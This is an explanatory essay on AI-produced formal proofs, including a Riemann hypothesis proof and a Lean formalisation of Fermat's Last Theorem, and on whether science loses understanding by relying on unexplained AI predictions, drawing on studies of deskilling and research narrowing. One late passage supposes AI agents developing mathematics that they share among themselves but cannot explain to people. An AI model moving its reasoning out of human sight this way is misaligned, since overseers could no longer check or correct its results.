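A mathematician can use a theorem without knowing how anyone proved it. Hindustan Times notes that large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if the hypothesis held. A later version needs fewer than a million rounds for a 300-digit number. The test is now certain to give the right answer, and people can use it without understanding theta lifts, one of the main tools in Alpöge's argument. The practical gain is small because computer scientists already had another test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

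Users have to know exactly which version of the hypothesis has a proof. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that if the hypothesis holds for certain functions outside the Dirichlet family, the decimal for 1/*p* takes *p* − 1 digits to repeat for infinitely many primes *p*. (For instance, 1/7 = 0.142857142857… repeats after six digits.) Alpöge's proof doesn't cover those functions, so it doesn't settle whether there are infinitely many such primes.

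In 2026 Claude produced a complete Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, as saying that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". But at a Royal Society meeting in October, Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Other mathematicians there complained that OpenAI and its rivals had flooded the field with nearly unreadable papers while keeping other results secret. Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it, so outsiders couldn't check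 the result or learn from it.

Checking can also help people understand. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2020 to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the subject well enough to be sure it was right. Six months later, they confirmed that it was. While writing the Lean code, they found a simpler way to prove part of it. Those gains came from people working through the proof line by line, which is unnecessary when an AI system writes the code by itself.

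Calegari called the Riemann proof "Amazing!" and looks forward to learning how it works. He tells his students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something "by button pressing." He thinks mathematicians who want to understand have a great deal to look forward to. That hope is reasonable, since a proof that is certainly correct gives them something worth studying, and they won't spend years on an argument that turns out to contain a fatal mistake.

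### Making the Riemann proof readable

Mathematicians and AI systems soon began simplifying the proof. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's note, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The original proof was about 230 times longer, so the difficulty of the theorems doesn't explain most of its length.

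Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that shortening a proof is a large part of making it understandable. If the same pattern occurs a thousand times, a mathematician can name it, prove it once and refer to it afterwards. A proof also becomes shorter when it uses ideas that readers already know. But length can't be the only measure, because Sernau's group also published an edition meant for people to read, and it is roughly four times as long as the compact one, at about 300,000 lines.

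Other mathematicians are writing guides in ordinary language. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout ranges of numbers that can start as far out as anyone likes.
2. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above 1/2 would conflict with that limit, so there are none.
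3. Apart from the zeros at negative even integers, the zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically around 1/2. A zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner at 0.7, so there are none below 1/2 either.

Number theorists have long understood arguments like those in the last two steps. The hard part is the limit on the sum, which depends on very long chains of theta lifts. Rubinstein has reached the same point in a guide he is writing with the help of three AI systems. The guide, which grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality like the one in the first step, then reduces that inequality to 13 claims in the language of classical number theory. It doesn't yet prove any of the 13 in full, and it relies partly on the Lean code.

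These guides could also diverge from the code, as OpenAI's paper did. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, proposes giving each idea and step in the written proof its own matching, named piece of code, so that the two are easier to compare. That wouldn't guarantee a faithful translation, and the written proof would have to be longer than usual. But a reader who doubted a step would know which piece of code to check.

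## What do scientists lose when they rely on predictions they cannot explain?

In his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines an alien scientist who visits Earth and leaves behind an oracle that "can predict the outcome of any possible experiment, but provides no explanations". Some philosophers, called instrumentalists, hold that scientific theories are only tools for making predictions. If they were right, scientists who had the oracle would have no further use for theories.

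Deutsch argues that scientists would still need explanations even if aliens gave them an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment. Engineers could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn how it would perform on a test flight, but they would have to design it first. If the oracle predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, they would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work in order to prevent the explosion. Deutsch points out that people already have something like this oracle, because they can learn the result of an experiment by carrying it out. The alien device would save them time and money, but scientists would still have to do the same thinking.

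Engineers could do somewhat more with an oracle than this suggests. They couldn't ask about every design, since one with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions, and asking about them all at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. But a program could start from one version, make small changes and keep those the oracle predicted would help. Physicists found their strange gravitational-wave detectors this way, using a simulator instead of an oracle.

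There is also a loophole in the thought experiment. A possible experiment is to let a hundred physicists study a problem for fifty years and then read what they have written. An oracle that could predict any experiment would have to predict their explanation too. Nobody can do this with AlphaFold, which predicts only the shapes of proteins. With a limited predictor of that kind, scientists would still have to do at least four things for themselves:

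- decide which experiments are worth asking about
- carry what they learn in one field over to another
- find out what is wrong when a prediction fails
- teach the next generation of scientists

Researchers have measured changes in which topics scientists study and in how well people work after getting help from AI. The claims about new fields and failed predictions rest mostly on argument and historical examples.

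### Choosing what to ask

In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera killed more people in the low-lying parts of London, where he believed noxious vapours collected. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that the pattern was real, but arose because the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A network trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer most. But Farr had organised his records around air quality, so the predictions would have given nobody a reason to test the water.

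Accurate predictions also can't help scientists choose between theories that predict the same things. Around 1900, most physicists thought light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether, which would hide the motion. Albert Einstein dropped the ether and assumed that everyone measures the same speed of light. At first both theories fitted the known experiments about equally well. But Einstein's assumption led him to conclude that mass and energy are equivalent, which physicists later used to develop nuclear power.

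Asimov Press worries about "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. Shalyt and colleagues argue that physicists can replace a theory when they find a contradiction in it, whereas developers can only retrain an opaque predictor when it fails, because it contains no stated principle to reject.

Those examples show how explanations helped scientists in the past, but scientists who use AI could keep looking for explanations. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues searched 41.3 million natural science papers for signs that AI had changed research, using a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as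 many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

These are correlations. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI, and they would probably have published more than their peers even without it. The narrowing may also reflect where AI is useful. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) summarises Hao's result as a move towards areas already rich in data. Scientists would need data even if they fully understood their models, so the narrowing may have little to do with opacity.

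The 4.63% figure is also hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues used a program to place papers on a kind of map, with similar subjects close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread. Nobody can translate a slightly smaller spread into a number of neglected questions. And if AI lets scientists write many more papers, they might cover more topics in total even if each thousand papers covers fewer.

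Structural biologists may have become more adventurous with AlphaFold 2. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, reported that researchers who used it submitted over 40% more newly measured protein structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. This is another correlation, and AlphaFold's developer publicised it, but it is some evidence that scientists can keep exploring when they have a good predictor.

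### Mistaking prediction for understanding

Scientists might also fail to notice that they understand less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three mistakes that people who rely on AI could make:

- **The illusion of explanatory depth.** Scientists have a model that predicts something accurately and believe that they therefore understand it.
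- **The illusion of exploratory breadth.** They believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **The illusion of objectivity.** They believe that an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

Brain research offers a plausible example of the first mistake. The neuroscientist and journalist Grace Huckins worked on programs that predict a person's traits from a brain scan. In Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025), Huckins recalls seeing little benefit in predicting from a scan whether someone has depression, because an interview is cheaper and easier. The predictions also revealed little about how depression works in the brain. A researcher could easily mistake accurate predictions for progress in understanding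 the illness.

Messeri and Crockett offered their account as a warning. A direct test would be fairly simple. Psychologists could give some scientists an accurate predictor, ask them how well they understand the subject, and then have them explain it. The evidence so far is less direct. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a speaker who co-wrote their paper sums up its forecast as "producing more, but understanding less". The speaker had expected to wait five years for evidence and thinks plenty arrived in two.

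There is good evidence that scientists are producing more. Besides Hao's figures, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers who started using language models then wrote 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. These figures don't measure how much the researchers understood.

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues came closer to testing overconfidence. They had 246 people use ChatGPT to help solve 20 problems from an American law-school entrance test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Most people judge their own work poorly even without AI, and these participants were judging a test score rather than their understanding. The result makes the illusion of explanatory depth more believable, but whether scientists have it remains unknown.

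### Are scientists giving up methods that explain?

Méndez Isla and colleagues looked for a shift towards prediction in scientists' choice of methods. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They then sorted the techniques by purpose, counting linear and logistic regression, whose weights a researcher can read, as *inference* (an attempt to learn how something works) and neural networks as *prediction*.

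Since about 2015, the number of papers that mention deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad area of science. In the health and social sciences, the number that mention regression has grown more slowly than the literature. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive methods are displacing inference in fields where researchers used to insist on interpretable results.

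"Displacing" is a strong word for this evidence, much of which concerns shares of papers. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers with regression and 100 with deep learning one year, and 110 and 300 the next. The share using regression falls from 50% to 27%, although more papers use it than before. The results for social science are also mixed. A comparison of the years before and after 2015 shows that regression held steady or grew slightly, but the yearly figures show a marked decline.

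The name of a technique is also only a rough guide to why a researcher used it. The doctors in the pneumonia project used logistic regression to predict who would die, while mathematicians used a neural network to find a theorem about knots. So the study shows that deep learning has spread very quickly, but it doesn't measure how much anyone understands.

Its findings since 2022 are more worrying. The fastest-growing techniques are now large language models, many of which companies run on their own computers. Scientists who use ChatGPT control only the prompt. They can't describe the training data or publish the weights so that others can repeat the work, as they could with a network they trained themselves, and the company may change the model before anyone tries to repeat the experiment. Scientists therefore lose some ability to check each other's results, but the cause is secrecy, and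 a company could remove much of the problem by releasing the weights.

### New fields and failed predictions

An explanation can be useful in fields far from the one it came from. The Transmitter gives the example of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that cells in the brain's visual area respond to edges at particular angles. They proposed that the brain builds up an image from simple features. A perfect forecast of when each cell would fire would not have contained that idea. Other neuroscientists applied it to hearing and touch, and it inspired the type of neural network that engineers later used to recognise photographs.

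James Clerk Maxwell's equations are an even clearer case. By the 1860s physicists had separate laws for different electrical and magnetic effects. Maxwell combined them into a set of equations, which implied that waves of electricity and magnetism could travel through empty space. Engineers eventually used those waves for radio. As Asimov Press notes, a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

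People choose such examples because they turned out well, and nobody has counted the explanations that led nowhere. The closest thing to an experiment is the transformer that predicted orbits but gave inconsistent answers about forces. That result doesn't show how often scientists miss an idea because they rely on a network's predictions.

Explanations also help people find mistakes. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept drifting from its calculated path. Astronomers knew what the calculation assumed, so they could list possible causes: some observations were bad, an unknown body was pulling on the planet, or Newton's law failed that far from the Sun. The cause turned out to be an unknown body, Neptune. An astronomer who had only a program trained on Uranus's past positions would have known that the forecast was off, but would have had no such list of possible causes to check.

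When an opaque system fails, scientists can still investigate by changing its inputs one at a time, as researchers did when they swapped letters on chest X-rays, or by testing it on cases outside the range of its training. This can take longer and miss more, but nobody has measured by how much. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) lists finding errors and connecting disciplines among the abilities scientists could lose if theories became opaque. He presents this as a risk to prepare for and still supports using AI in science.

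### Losing skill and failing to pass it on

Jeannot also worries about the training of scientists. A doctoral student learns from a supervisor both facts and a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result. If an AI system does in hours what takes a student three years, a university may buy more computers and take fewer students. Output would rise at first, but a generation later there might be too few experts left to notice when the system was wrong.

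University of Toronto's *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?* compares AI systems to the caricature of a farmer who predicts the weather perfectly from experience and gut feeling. The skill is lost when the farmer dies, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can copy the network. But Jeannot points out that computers become obsolete within three to five years and developers have to retrain their models as knowledge advances. People therefore need to keep enough expertise to build the next system and judge whether it is any good.

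The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

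| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the clinics had AI, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the clinics had AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance alone would not easily produce a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

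But something else may have changed. The clinics did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have been different. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it. The software may have made up for only part of their lost skill, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. A trial that randomly gave some doctors the software for a few months, then tested all of them without it, could separate these possibilities.

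Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without a chatbot, and about as well as them on the exam.

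This is stronger evidence that AI help can stop people from learning, and it also shows that a different design can largely prevent the harm. But neither study has much to do with unexplained predictions. A chatbot can explain its answers to a student, and a doctor can see for herself whether the spot the software marked is a growth. If the doctors and students lost anything, it was probably because they practised less, so a perfect explanation of the network wouldn't have helped.

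### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People improved their tools for thousands of years with little idea of why the improvements worked. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues reproduced this in a laboratory (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*). They gave people a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible.

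Two things matter. If a wheel of mass *M* and radius *R* rolls down a slope of angle θ without slipping, and its weight is balanced around the axle, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I / MR²).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *I*, the moment of inertia, is larger when the mass is farther from the axle. With all the mass at the rim, *I* equals *MR*² and the wheel accelerates half as fast as it would with all the mass at the axle, so it takes about 1.4 times as long to reach the bottom. Moving the weights inward therefore helps. Unbalancing the wheel so that its heavier side starts high also helps, because that side gives the wheel an extra push as it falls.

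Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. The wheels became faster from one person to the next, but participants' understanding of why did not improve. When the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, people late in the chain did no better than people at the start.

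In half of the 28 chains, participants also passed on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels faster. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited a theory about the weights' distance from the axle understood that factor better but the wheel's balance worse, and they tried fewer unbalanced wheels. Explanations can therefore narrow a search too, as they did for physicists who were sure of the ether.

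The wheel task made it very easy to progress without understanding, because participants could test each arrangement in seconds, failure had no consequences, and the track never changed. Participants didn't have to build a wheel for a different track or repair one that had stopped working, tasks where a correct theory of both factors should have helped most. The experiment also tested only short theories by beginners, which are a poor proxy for theories like Newton's.

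### Could useful results go unused?

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a more practical loss, arguing that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". AI systems might make discoveries in terms that no doctor, engineer or regulator could follow, and those discoveries would then sit unused in a vast pile of output.

In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour, and the share of new mothers who died in his clinic fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still rejected the practice, partly because his explanation, that particles from corpses caused the deaths, made no sense to them. They accepted it decades later, when germ theory gave them a reason to believe it.

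As a general rule, though, the claim is too strong. The essay itself mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although, as with lithium, scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors only need to understand the instruction, such as which pill to give and to whom. If an AI system could state a discovery only in its own concepts, doctors wouldn't have even an instruction they could understand.

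So far, the number of results seems to be a bigger obstacle than their strangeness. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them especially stable. A chemist can read the formula and structure of any of them. But laboratories had independently made only 736, and when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed a sample, they found little evidence of materials that were new, believable and useful. The crystals went unused because nobody had time to make them or a reason to pick one over another.

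### Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

Mario Krenn, who led the search for new detectors, thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, so he finds it unacceptable that computers may soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science". Been Kim, who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, has a more personal concern. She wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

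Huckins is more divided. The description of Huckins's *The Prediction Revolution* says scientists have used AI "oracles" to design possible drugs and to help paralysed people speak again. Those are large benefits, and nobody had to understand the predictions to get them. In the interview with Stanford University, Huckins says that scientists used to need understanding for such benefits and now often don't, and asks whether "understanding might be deprioritized in science" as a result.

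A biologist puzzled by a prediction from AlphaFold has nobody to ask how the system works, whereas a physicist could explain how a brain scanner produces an image. This difference weakens the reply that scientists have long depended on instruments they couldn't explain, as the first astronomers with telescopes did.

Prediction can leave scientists more time for theory. Huckins makes this point about AlphaFold. Someone with a hypothesis about how proteins fold once needed months of laboratory work to test it, and can now compare it with millions of predicted structures. This works as long as the predictions are accurate enough for the purpose and someone still funds theoretical work. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer are also optimistic, arguing that scientists have more left to do than ever.

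Shalyt and colleagues want AI systems that help physicists find principles. They also consider the possibility that AI agents will someday develop mathematics that they can share with one another but can't explain to people. In that case, "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress", and physicists would have trouble even recognising that the agents had discovered something important.

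It is uncertain whether anyone will pay for understanding. The Transmitter observes that the two main American agencies for science and medical research spend over $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency. It concludes that taxpayers are buying cures and technology and would probably be content to get them without understanding. That may be true of medicine, where patients want to recover, but it is much less true of the study of black holes or the early universe, which has few practical uses. If a program predicted every measurement in cosmology but nobody could explain why the predictions were right, people would have gained very little, because they were paying mostly for an explanation.
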